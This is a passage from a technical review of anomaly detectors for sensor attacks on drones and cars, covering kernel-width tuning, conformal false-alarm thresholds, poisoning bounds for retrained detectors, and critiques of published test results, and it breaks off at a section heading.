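The trace criterion matches the labelled data on both the Shuttle and Tennessee Eastman datasets, but the F1 scores can mislead. F1 here appears to measure how well the detector recognizes normal readings, which make up about 80% of the Shuttle data, so a detector that accepted every reading would score nearly 0.9. No kernel width worked well on Tennessee Eastman.

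In the original paper on the peak criterion, Kakde and colleagues found that it gave widths of 14 to 18 on the Shuttle data, which includes the best width of 17. Chaudhuri and colleagues got a width of 5 from the same criterion and dataset. The results may differ because the second derivative has to be estimated from a grid of trial widths, and the result depends on the grid.

Trittenbach, Böhm and Assent (2019), in *Active Learning of SVDD Hyperparameter Values*, tested three other rules on 16 datasets. They measured Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A rule based on distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours scored zero or less on 8 datasets, and a rule based on artificial outliers did so on 13. Settings chosen using 50 labelled readings did better on most datasets. The test was harder than a novelty detector's usual task because the training data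 included the outliers. Even the best settings found by a search using every label scored below 0.15 on 6 datasets.

### Tuning on artificial outliers

A builder without examples of attacks can also choose settings by generating artificial outliers. The builder fits the detector to normal data with each combination of settings and keeps the combination that makes the fewest errors on the outliers and on normal readings. The simplest version scatters the outliers evenly over a box around the normal data, so the share that the detector accepts measures how much of the box it treats as normal. Among settings with the same false-alarm rate, the procedure therefore favours the one that accepts the smallest region. That is the best choice under the unstated assumption that an attack is equally likely to produce any reading in the box. However, a spoofed position close to the planned route is probably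 far more common than one at a random point on the map.

Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017), in *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection*, tuned SVDD using evenly scattered outliers and tested it on 96 datasets made from real measurements. This beat two tuning rules that used only the normal data. However, the test anomalies were also evenly scattered, over a box with twice the bounds of the normal data, so the tests shared the assumption behind the tuning. In one simulation the anomalies followed a bell curve instead, and the method still found a reasonable kernel width.

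Evenly scattered outliers also become too easy to detect as the number of measurements grows. If the box is twice as wide as the normal data in every direction, normal values fill half of the box when there is one measurement, but only 1/1,024 of it when there are ten. Almost every artificial outlier then has at least one value outside its normal range, so any sensible setting will reject it. Such outliers cannot help a builder choose between settings that differ on subtler attacks.

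*Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) compared 11 ways of generating outliers on 16 datasets, none of them from vehicles. It measured detection with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The median score was 0.84 when the test outliers were scattered evenly over a box, but only 0.18 when they were genuine. A detector's results on artificial outliers can therefore be a very poor predictor of its results on genuine ones.

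Harder outliers generally produced better detectors. The best method drew each measurement separately from a bell curve fitted to the normal data, and its detectors had a median score of 0.49, against 0.21 for the evenly filled box. These medians combine results on artificial and genuine test outliers, and from detectors that used the outliers for training and those that used them only for tuning. Drawing each measurement separately suits vehicles because it can pair a gyroscope reading from a turn with a compass reading from straight flight, as many sensor attacks do. Steinbuss and Böhm do not recommend the method for every case, because the results varied so much between datasets.

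The tuning procedure gives equal weight to missed outliers and rejected normal readings. It would therefore favor a setting that catches six more of every 100 outliers but raises five more false alarms per 100 normal readings, which is a poor trade-off for a fleet that is rarely attacked. A builder can avoid this by choosing a false-alarm rate first, then comparing settings only by how many outliers they catch at that rate.

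### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The usual way to set a threshold is to score normal readings and take a quantile, such as the 95th percentile for a 5% false-alarm rate. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) used the 95th percentile of healthy scores to detect damaged propeller blades on drones, which are faults rather than attacks. The detector caught 81.2% of cases with 5% blade damage and 93.0% with 10% damage. But the scores used to set the threshold have a 5% false-alarm rate by construction, so that figure doesn't show what the rate would be on new readings. Elsewhere in the same paper, detecting 80% of faults required a false-alarm rate of 20.4%.

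*Conformal calibration* turns the quantile into a guarantee. The builder trains the detector on some of the normal data and scores $n$ other normal readings, the calibration set. For a new reading with score $S$, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge S}{n + 1}$$

The detector raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the builder will tolerate. If the new reading is normal, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$. This bound requires the calibration readings and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the scores, whatever method produced them.

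The guarantee does not cover how often the detector catches attacks. A detector that output random numbers would satisfy it, but would catch attacks no more often than it raised false alarms. With $n$ calibration scores, the p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. The drone fleet in the earlier example needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 120,000 for half its alarms to be correct, so it would need about 120,000 calibration scores, or nearly 17 hours of flight at two scores per second.

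The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while a builder usually has only one. Suppose that the builder collects 1,000 independent normal scores and puts the threshold at the highest. A new normal score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so the expected false-alarm rate is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For the actual rate to exceed some value $x$, all 1,000 calibration scores must have missed the top fraction $x$ of normal scores. Each misses it with probability $1 - x$, so

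$$P(\text{false-alarm rate} > x) = (1 - x)^{1000}$$

For $x = 0.3\%$ this is 0.05, so one builder in 20 would have a detector with at least three times the expected number of false alarms, more than 21 per hour instead of about 7. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that, in general, the false alarm rate follows a beta distribution across builders. With 10,000 scores and the threshold at the tenth highest, the expected rate is still 0.1%, but the rate that one builder in 20 would exceed falls to about 0.16%.

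Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction for builders who must rely on a single calibration set. It increases the p-values so that the guarantee holds individually for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but this lowers the detection rate.

### Why a long recording contains few independent scores

The calculation assumed independent scores, but successive windows of a flight resemble each other. At two windows per second, 1,000 scores take a little over eight minutes to collect. If conditions such as wind and speed change every 25 seconds and the score stays the same in between, the 1,000 scores contain only 20 independent values. A window from a later flight exceeds the highest of them with probability 1/21, so the expected false-alarm rate is 4.8%, not 0.1%. The actual rate has a 5% chance of exceeding 14%.

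Real scores do not stay constant and then jump, and mathematicians have extended the guarantee to series whose readings gradually become independent of earlier ones. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) divides the calibration data into blocks and adds correction terms that depend on how much dependence remains across a block. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) shows that the guarantee weakens by an amount of order $\sqrt{t/n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration readings and $t$ is roughly the number of readings before the series becomes independent of its past. For $t = 50$, keeping this amount below 0.1% would take about 50 million readings, ignoring constants. Calibration often works better in practice because these bounds allow for bad cases, but the bounds are too loose to certify a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from an ordinary set of flight logs.

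Dependence also makes it harder to judge whether a detector is working as intended. If the target is 1% false alarms and an operator counts 2% on a flight, the operator needs to know whether the difference could be chance. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives how much variation to expect when readings depend on earlier ones. With very long-lasting dependence, the variation may not follow a bell curve, so the usual error bars would be wrong.

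One remedy is to treat each flight as one observation. If a builder takes the highest score from each of 99 normal flights and sets the threshold at the highest of those, the probability of any false alarm on the next flight is at most 1%. This holds however the windows within a flight depend on each other, but the flights themselves must be exchangeable, and the builder needs 99 of them to set one threshold.

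### When normal operation changes

Flights stop being exchangeable when the weather, load or route changes. Suppose that a drone's normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 3.09 above the average, for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a heavier payload raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate becomes 1.8%. At two windows per second, that is an increase from about 7 false alarms per hour to about 130. Raising the threshold by 1 restores the old rate, but on flights without the heavier payload, it reduces the detection rate for an attack that adds 3 to the score from 46% to 14%.

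Wind can have a much larger effect. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) tested a detector that combines rules mined from flight data with unsupervised learning. On simulated missions without anomalies, the rules flagged 2.33% of the data. In heavy wind, they flagged almost all of the data, even though the drone completed its mission. The paper counts this as a success because it treats wind as an anomaly that the detector should report, but an operator looking for attacks would have had an almost continuous false alarm. The unsupervised part flagged very little of the same mission.

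A new airframe may require a new model. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* applied its blade-damage method to a second drone, with four rotors instead of six, and reached an AUC of 0.986 after refitting its models of healthy and damaged flight to data from that drone. This result supports reusing the method but not the fitted detector, and the refitting required examples of damage.

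Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a known bound on how far such changes can push the false-alarm rate above its target:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{W + 1}\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for calibration score $i$, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The number $d_i$, also between 0 and 1, measures how much swapping that score with the new one would change the distribution of the whole sequence. If every $d_i$ is 0.05, a target rate of 0.1% guarantees only that the actual rate is below about 5.1%.

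The bound suggests giving less weight to calibration scores from unlike conditions. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights during operation, adjusting them until recent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as those of normal readings should. But a smaller total weight $W$ limits how rare false alarms can be, because the p-value cannot fall below $1/(W+1)$. The method also assumes that past scores are mostly normal, so scores from a long attack could end up among those used for comparison.

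Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a related correction for when the mix of conditions changes but normal behaviour in each condition does not. If a tenth of the calibration flights were windy and half the new ones are, the correction gives the windy calibration flights more weight. It can't help with conditions missing from the calibration data, such as ice on the propellers.

They also describe a method for detecting changed conditions. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each new p-value. Small p-values raise the score and large ones lower it, so three consecutive p-values of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125. If each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 in unchanged conditions is at most 1%. P-values from successive flight windows usually violate this condition, and those computed from a fixed calibration set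 do not strictly satisfy it either. An alarm also does not distinguish an attack from a change in the weather.

### Retraining on data that an attacker can influence

Retraining on all readings from recent flights can help the detector adapt to a lasting change, but it will also learn from any attacks in those readings. If it learns only from readings it accepts, it may never learn about strong wind, because it rejects windy readings. Even accepted readings carry the risk that Axelsson raised, that an attacker gradually trains the detector to treat attacks as normal. This is called *poisoning* the training data.

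*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates the limits of poisoning against a simple detector that accepts any reading within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and updates that average as new readings arrive. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the detector completely and can add data, but cannot alter data already stored.

If all the new data come from the attacker, the number of false readings needed to shift the detector's average depends on which old readings the detector discards, if any. If it keeps them all, each new reading counts for less than the one before, and the number of false readings needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift. If it keeps only a fixed number of readings, the number needed grows in proportion to the shift. Starting from 1,000 readings, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,000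 false readings in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. Discarding old data lets a detector adapt to a new payload or season, but it also makes the detector easier to attack.

Limiting the attacker's share of the new data gives much stronger protection. If that share is $q$, the expected shift never exceeds $q/(1-q)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. For a share of 5%, that is about 0.05 radii. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all genuine normal readings. To remove that assumption, Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard that stops the updates and restores an earlier state when the false-alarm rate passes a limit. With a limit of 1%, the bound for an attacker with a 5% share is still only about 0.06 radii.

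They also tested poisoning on real web traffic, with a detector trained on 250 normal requests and an attacker who controlled all the new data. The detector accepted each of 20 kinds of attack after the attacker had overwritten at most 35% of the training data.

The attacker's share of the training data depends on which vehicles supply that data. If a drone retrains only on its own last hour of data, a long spoofing attack could make every position in that data false. In a fleet that pools its logs, the same flight would make up a small share of the new data, unless many drones flew through the same interference. The bounds apply only to this averaging detector, so someone building an autoencoder can't use them to calculate a safe share.

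## How one-class detectors have performed in tests

A detector trained only on normal data can still get a higher test score from attack data if its builder used recordings of the same attack to choose the features, settings or threshold. An *unseen attack* is one whose type appears in none of the data used to build the detector, including the data used for those choices. A *held-out attack test* measures a detector on attack types that its builder deliberately kept out of every step of building it.

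Most published tests on drones meet only a weaker condition, which is that the training data contained no attacks.

### What a held-out attack test requires

To test a detector on unknown attacks, the builder has to set aside whole types of attack rather than just some rows or flights, because a second recording of the same spoofing attack looks much like the first. With three types, the builder can tune the detector on two and test it on the third, then repeat this with each of the others held out. Kus and colleagues rotated attack categories this way when they tested supervised classifiers on pipeline data. A stricter approach is to use no attacks until the final test.

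Every setting has to be final before a detector is tested on held-out attacks, or the reported detection rate may be too high. Suppose ten detectors each have a 50% chance of catching any one attack, and a researcher tries them all on the same 20 attacks. The best of the ten will catch about 13.4 on average. A paper that reported only that detector would give a detection rate of about 67%, although its true rate is 50%.

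The test must also measure false alarms on normal flights that were not used to build the detector, at the same threshold used to measure the detection rate.

Finally, the number of separate attacks matters more than the number of attacked rows, since the rows from one attack resemble each other. If a detector catches all of $n$ independent attacks, the highest miss rate $m$ that is still plausible at the usual 5% level satisfies

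$$(1-m)^n = 0.05$$

For six attacks, $m$ is 39%. A builder would need 59 attacks, all detected, to bring it below 5%.

### Early tests on drones

Much of the early research uses the same public collection of flight logs, *UAV Attack Dataset*. Whelan, Sangarapillai and colleagues recorded normal and attacked flights both in simulation and with a real quadcopter. The simulated attacks are GPS spoofing and a flood of messages that ties up the drone's communications. The live attacks, carried out in a radio-shielded facility, are GPS spoofing and jamming. Whelan and colleagues warn that the simulated data are less accurate and recommend using the live data where possible.

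In the master's thesis *MAVIDS*, Whelan (2021) trained one-class classifiers on flight logs and ran them on board the drone so that detection could continue when jamming cut the link to the ground. The best macro F1 scores were 90.57% for live GPS spoofing and 94.3% for live jamming.

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing attacked data and one for recognizing normal data. Normal data are usually plentiful and easy to recognize, so the second score tends to be high and raises the average. The hypothetical detector in the first section has an F1 of 0.62 on attacked windows and 0.99 on normal windows, so its macro F1 is 0.81 even though more than half its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would get about 0.5. A macro F1 of 90.57% could therefore be the average of 0.99 on normal data and 0.82 on attacks.

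The live spoofing was also obvious. In the published recordings, the true position is in Shanghai and the false one is more than 100 kilometres away, so a simple limit on how far a drone can move between two fixes would have caught the switch. If the thesis scores come from these recordings, they are little evidence of how well the detectors would catch a spoofed position a few metres off course.

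Park, Park and Kim (2020), in *Unsupervised Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle with Less Labeling Effort*, used the simulated logs to train and test an autoencoder. They trained it on one normal 25-minute flight, sampled every half second, for about 3,000 readings. They tested it on two flights, one with an 11-second denial-of-service attack (the flood of messages) and one with a 28-second spoofing attack, for a total of about 78 attacked readings. The reconstruction error rose sharply during both attacks. Park and colleagues plotted the errors but did not set a threshold, so the study has no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

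The training data contained no attacks, but Park and colleagues also used the attacked flights to choose features, which fitted the detector's inputs to the two attacks in the test. They dropped any measurement that stayed constant in both the normal and the attacked flights. This rule would keep a status value that changed only under one of the two attacks but remove one that would change only under a third kind, and the detector would then lose its best chance of catching that third attack.

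The inputs included latitude and longitude, and all the normal training data came from a single flight. A harmless flight over another town might therefore have produced errors as large as those from an attack. The test could not have shown this, because its normal readings came from the attacked flights, just before each attack.

### Detecting GPS attacks from motor signals

In *Secured UAV Navigation*, Alva, Martinez Moreno and colleagues tested a detector that reads the four signals that control a quadcopter's motor speeds instead of sensor data. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the GPS data cannot easily falsify these signals too. They connected a real flight controller to a simulated flight and collected 2,824 normal samples and 674 from jamming or spoofing attacks. They reported accuracies of 75.87% for the local outlier factor, 74.17% for a one-class SVM and 71.59% for an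 isolation forest.

The local outlier factor caught 63.8% of attacked samples with a false-alarm rate of 9.73%. At two samples per second, that would mean about 700 false alarms per hour. In the same paper, a detector that used the ordinary sensor data had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the motor signals.

Even these figures overstate the method's performance. The precision, detection rate and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about 54% of the test samples came from attacks, but attacks make up 19% of the recordings. With another setting, whose results are consistent with the 19% share, the local outlier factor had a precision of 46% and an accuracy of 78%, which is lower than the 81% accuracy that a detector would have at that share if it never raised an alarm.

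Alva and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for each method and compared their results on jamming and spoofing attacks. The settings included the share of training samples to reject, which fixes the threshold. Both attacks were therefore part of the tuning, and the study tested no other attacks.

Motor signals could still serve as a second source of evidence despite the weak results. A false position affects the motors only through the flight controller's corrections, which can resemble ordinary manoeuvres. The residual detectors also use the drone's measured motion, and comparing it with the motor signals provides information that the four signals alone do not contain.

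### The Cranfield comparison

In 2021, Fraser, Al-Rubaye and colleagues at Cranfield University compared more methods on more aircraft in *Enhancing the Security of Unmanned Aerial Systems using Digital-Twin Technology*. They used logs of six aircraft from the same public collection, each with 1,163 to 3,858 normal rows and only 44 to 50 spoofed ones. They trained six methods on normal rows and averaged the results over the aircraft.

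| Method | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 56.1% | 79.8% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| One-class SVM | 62.6% | 61.9% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, single rows | 95.0% | 99.7% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder, windows of 6 rows (LSTM) | 99.1% | 97.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder, windows of 4 rows (convolutional) | 97.7% | 99.5% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

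The spoofed rows for each aircraft come from a single 30-second attack, so the comparison covers only six attacks, all of one type. By the earlier formula, detecting all of six independent attacks is compatible with a miss rate of 39%, and these six are not fully independent because they use the same technique. The three autoencoders' results differ by only a few rows. Fraser and colleagues say the data are too limited to show that windows work better than single rows.

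They also describe the logs as real flight data, but the logs appear to be simulated. A library's catalogue entry for the multi-aircraft data by Whelan and colleagues describes survey flights of about 20 minutes in a simulator, with false GPS messages replacing the normal ones for 30 seconds. This matches the attacks in the comparison. Two of the aircraft are also called "PX4 Standard", after the autopilot rather than a manufacturer's model. Abruptly replacing one stream of messages with another is probably easier to detect than gradually taking over a real receiver.

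#### Thresholds that depended on the attack

Fraser and colleagues set each autoencoder's threshold for reconstruction error at the average error on normal data plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple was 30 for the single-row autoencoder and 20 for the other two. They then checked these numbers on part of the test data that contained spoofed rows.

A builder with only normal data would probably not choose a threshold of 20 or 30 standard deviations. Three is more usual. At a threshold of 20, an attack that raised the error to 15 standard deviations above average would raise no alarm, even though the error would be far outside the normal range.

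The leak does little harm to the result for this one spoofing attack, because the AUC of 1.00 shows that the simulated attack was easy to separate from these flights. But Fraser and colleagues also argue that a novelty detector can catch unseen attacks, as long as the attack shows in the data. Their experiment cannot support this, because it included only one type of attack, and that type had helped to confirm the threshold. A subtler attack could produce errors well above normal and still not reach the alarm threshold.

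#### Why the one-class SVM did badly

The one-class SVM's F1 of 0.62 is at least as likely to result from its settings as from the method being unsuitable for drones. Its AUC was only 0.70, so a different threshold would not have fixed the problem. The local outlier factor had a lower F1 but an AUC of 0.92, which suggests that its anomaly score was much better but its threshold was poorly chosen.

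Fraser and colleagues used $\nu = 0.0005$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$. Training can reject no more than $\nu n$ of the $n$ training rows, which is below 2 even for the aircraft with 3,858 normal rows. The boundary therefore had to enclose all but at most one training row, however odd the rows were.

The tiny $\gamma$ matters more. After rescaling, each measurement has a variance of 1, so the average squared distance between two rows is twice the number of measurements. With at most 88 measurements, that is 176 or less, and the kernel between two normal rows averages at least $e^{-0.0176} = 0.98$. The detector treats almost all rows as nearly identical. When $\gamma$ times the squared distance is this small, $e^{-u}$ is close to $1-u$, and the detector's function becomes

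$$f(x) \approx 1 - \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \|x_i - x\|^2 = \text{constant} - \gamma \|x - c\|^2, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

This is a plain sphere around a single centre $c$, so it loses the Gaussian kernel's main advantage, a boundary that can curve around the data. Hovering, climbing and cruising form separate clusters, and a sphere large enough to hold them all also includes the empty space between them. The detector therefore accepts spoofed rows that fall there.

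The SVM in the motor-signal study had the same weakness. Its four inputs ran from 0 to 1, so the squared distance between two training samples could not exceed 4. Even with the largest $\gamma$ that Alva and colleagues tried, 0.0033, the kernel value never fell below 0.98. We can't learn much from either study about how a well-tuned one-class SVM would perform.

Fraser and colleagues used cross-validation on training and validation data to choose among many combinations of settings. If those data contained only normal rows, the search would tend to select lenient settings, because a detector that accepts every row makes no mistakes on normal ones. If the data included spoofed rows, the researchers chose the settings partly by using examples of the attack.

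The data preparation also put the SVM at a disadvantage. Its measurements were compressed with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. PCA was set to keep 85% of the variance for the SVM, 90% for the isolation forest, and 95% for the local outlier factor. The autoencoders received the uncompressed measurements.

Compression of this kind can remove the evidence of an attack. If two rescaled speed measurements have a correlation of 0.99, their shared direction contains 99.5% of the variance, so PCA set to retain 85% of the variance keeps that direction and discards the difference between the measurements. If an attacker then raises one speed by 3 standard deviations, the reading moves by 21 standard deviations in the discarded direction but by an unremarkable 1.5 in the shared direction.

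All six methods also had to use the same settings on every aircraft. The averages may therefore hide large differences between aircraft, since an F1 of 0.62 can come from near-perfect results on some and near-zero results on others. Fraser and colleagues report that the SVM, isolation forest and local outlier factor were difficult to make work well on all six aircraft.

### Rules and unsupervised learning on drone faults

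*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports some of the best recent results on drones, but for faults and strong wind, not attacks. Its detector raises an alarm if a reading breaks any of 44 rules or if most of its five unsupervised models flag it. On simulated flights, it detected an average of 93.84% of anomalies across six cases. The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 2.33% in one comparison and 2.92% in another. The table shows how often the rules, the majority vote and two of the five models flagged each kind of data.

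| Data | Rules | Vote of five models | SVM | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flights on random routes | 2.3% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.1% |
| Wind too strong for the mission | 99.4% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 97.0% |
| Weaker wind, mission completed | 96.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 96.1% |
| Motors at 70% of capacity | 28.1% | 64.3% | 75.1% | 99.6% |
| Roll angle stuck at its maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
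| Barometer stuck at zero | 100% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 69.7% |
| Engine shut off in flight | 98.6% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 98.6% |

The local outlier factor has the highest detection rates of the individual models because it flags nearly everything, including 87% of normal flight. For the barometer fault, its detection rate is lower than its false-alarm rate. This is probably because the training data contained 450 rows from repeated flights around the same four waypoints, while the random missions went elsewhere. A model that has learned one route can treat any other route as abnormal, which is also the risk in the study by Park and colleagues.

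The rules catch a barometer fault that the vote mostly missed. The barometer's status is always 1 in normal flight, and a rule requires it to be 1, so a value of 0 always breaks the rule. The vote caught only 2.5% of these readings. The paper attributes this to the fault being constant, without sudden changes. Scale may be a better explanation, because the models used raw measurements in their original units. The vote always caught the stuck roll angle, which was also constant but differed from normal by about 3, while the barometer status differed by only 1. Park's filter would have discarded a status value like this one unless it changed in the attacked flights.

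The paper also tested an earlier neural network, which learns to predict the next reading in a normal flight and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off. With a threshold of two standard deviations, it flagged 95% of the crash data and 38% of normal flight. At three standard deviations, the figures were 5% and 13%. A builder without examples of faults could have chosen either threshold.

Rules and models together caught far more than the models alone, but a rule works only if it includes the right measurement. With weakened motors, only 28% of readings broke a rule, and the combined detector caught 68%. No flight contained deliberate interference, so the average of 93.84% does not measure how well the detector catches attacks, in which a person may choose false values that look plausible.

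### Cameras and cars

Camera images are harder to model than flight logs. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in a driving simulator against three attacks on a car's cameras. The attacks blur the image, cover it with coloured strips, or add faint patterns that make the driving software detect objects that are not there. One of the comparison methods was an anomaly detector based on kernel PCA, which learns the main directions of variation in normal image features and scores an image by how badly those directions reproduce its features.

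The test used 1,780 clean images and 890 for each attack. The better of two versions of kernel PCA recognized every blurred image. It also labelled every image with coloured strips correctly, but gave the same label to almost everything else, including 99% of the clean images. It recognized none of the images with false objects. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the blurred images were partly separated from the clean ones, while images from the other two attacks were mixed in with them.

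The reported AUC was 1.0 for blur, 0.63 for strips and 0.5 for false objects. These values are less informative than they look because each equals the average of the detection rate and the share of other images that the method correctly ruled out, which is what a single fixed threshold would give. Another threshold might have done better on the strips, but the overlap in the plot suggests that the features contained little sign of the subtler attacks.

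This was also an easier task than a held-out test. An anomaly score alone cannot distinguish three attacks, so the labelling step must have used examples of them. Sahu and colleagues' proposed detector classified every test image correctly, but it had trained on the same three attacks.

Mohammadi and colleagues set the basic thresholds of their GPS check on a car's position using driving without attacks, so their evaluation comes closer to a held-out test. But the check achieved its high accuracy on large attacks that the researchers designed themselves, so the test shows little about smaller shifts. The contrast with the camera results fits the earlier argument for using physically linked measurements.

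### The studies against the requirements

None of the six studies in the table meets every requirement.

| Study | Anomalies in the test | Kept out of features and settings? | Kept out of the threshold? | False alarms on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whelan | Live spoofing and jamming | Unclear; best scores reported | Unclear; best scores reported | Included only in macro F1 |
| Park and colleagues | One message flood and one spoofing attack, simulated | No, attacked flights helped choose features | No threshold set | Not measured |
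| Alva and colleagues | Jamming and spoofing, partly simulated | No, results on attacks guided settings | No, settings fixed the threshold | 9.7% |
| Fraser and colleagues | Six spoofing attacks of one type, apparently simulated | Unclear | No, checked on spoofed rows | Included only in precision and accuracy |
| *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* | Six cases of faults and wind, simulated | Apparently | Apparently | 2.3% to 2.9% |
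| Sahu and colleagues (kernel PCA) | Three camera attacks, simulated | No, labels required examples | No, labels required examples | 99% |

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* comes closest to a full test of detecting unknown attacks. It built its rules and models from normal flights and engineers' knowledge, then tested them on several different anomalies and on new routes, but it did not test them on attacks. It also had little normal test data, so its false alarm rate of 2.33% on 278 rows represents only six or seven false alarms.

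When studies share a dataset, its attacks can also shape a new detector's design even if the builder never opens the attacked files, because earlier work shows which measurements and methods separated those attacks. No single study can avoid this problem, but a separate team would solve it by keeping its attack recordings private until the detector is final.

### Datasets for a better test

*AI-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for UAV Systems* (Islam, Mahmoud and Sheltami, 2025) reviewed more than 70 studies and found that many detectors meant for drones had been trained on data from ordinary computer networks. In one study it cites, models trained on such data misclassified 46% of GPS spoofing attempts in real drone logs. Islam and colleagues also rebuilt several detectors and ran them on other datasets, where they did not match their high published scores. They recommend testing across datasets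 as standard practice.

Drone datasets also have problems. Attacks sometimes make up less than 10% of the samples. Scripts usually label the data, and may mark an attack where there was none or miss a real one. Simulations leave out radio effects, irregular timing and changes in motor current. Even basic descriptions of the datasets can be unreliable. Islam and colleagues list the ALFA dataset in a table as containing spoofing and jamming, but describe it in their text as a record of engine failures and actuator faults.

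Some newer datasets could support part of a held-out test. *A DATASET for GPS Spoofing Detection on Unmanned Aerial System* (Aissou, 2022) combines real receiver data with three simulated types of spoofing. The receiver was placed on a car driving at up to 60 miles per hour, to imitate a drone in flight, and on three buildings, to imitate hovering. A builder could tune a detector on two types and hold out the third, although success on the third would not show that the detector could catch a false gyroscope reading. *Drone Sensor Fusion Dataset* (Sadeghpour) adds to drone logs a simulated attack that alters GPS and inertial data together. This dataset could serve as a hard final test for a detector tuned on GPS spoofing alone.

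The best resource for measuring false alarms is *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), which contains no attacks. It has 1,396 real flight logs, more than 52 hours in total, from drones with different sensors flying indoors and outdoors. Some flights contain natural anomalies, such as mechanical trouble or errors in altitude and position. At two windows per second, 52 hours gives about 374,000 windows. On that many normal windows, a detector with the false-alarm rate of 1 in 120,000 that the earlier drone fleet needed should raise about three false alarms. The 25 minutes of normal flight in the study by Park and colleagues was too little to test such a rate.

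Kabaoglu and Sariel also note that a team may need hundreds of flights to encounter one natural anomaly. Their anomalous flights would let a builder measure how often a detector mistakes a fault for an attack, which matters if the drone responds to a supposed attack by discarding a sensor. But the flights average just over two minutes, so a builder cannot use them to test how a detector behaves on an hour-long mission as the battery drains and the wind changes.

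## Why an unseen attack can score as normal

The builder of a novelty detector has data only from $P$, the distribution of normal readings. Let $Q$ be the distribution of readings under some attack. For each reading, the detector tests the hypothesis that the reading came from $P$. If the builder also knew $Q$, the best score would be the ratio of the two densities, $q(x)/p(x)$. Without $Q$, the builder can set the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate.

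### A ceiling on the detection rate

At a given threshold, every detector raises an alarm on some set $A$ of possible readings. Its false-alarm rate is $F = P(A)$ and its detection rate is $D = Q(A)$. The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Since no set can exceed this difference,

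$$D = F + \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big) \le F + TV(P,Q)$$

Suppose a normal reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts it by half a standard deviation. The two curves cross midway, at 0.25, so the total variation distance between them is $2\Phi(0.25) - 1 \approx 0.20$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than about 21% of the attacked readings.

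The usual two-sided test does far worse. It raises an alarm beyond 2.58 in either direction, so its detection rate is

$$P(Z > 2.08) + P(Z < -3.08) \approx 0.02$$

Even a builder who knew the direction of the shift would catch only 3.4%, because a detector can reach the ceiling for this attack only at a false-alarm rate of 40%. The ceiling applies to whatever the detector scores at one time, so combining evidence from many readings can raise it.

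In the extreme case, an attacker replays normal readings and the detector scores them one instant at a time. If the replayed readings have the same distribution as live ones, then $Q = P$, the total variation distance is zero, and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate therefore flags only 1% of the replayed readings. A larger neural network would not help, because no calculation on the same readings can increase the distance between the two distributions.

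Adding a second measurement can expose an attack that looks normal in the first. Suppose that a drone turns 10% of the time, that its gyroscope and compass always agree on when it is turning, and that an attacker replays gyroscope readings at moments unrelated to the drone's real motion. The gyroscope still shows a turn 10% of the time, but it now disagrees with the compass in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of instants. A detector that compares the two catches those instants with no false alarms, while one that reads only the gyroscope flags attacked instants no more often than normal ones.

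### A score can miss an attack that another would catch

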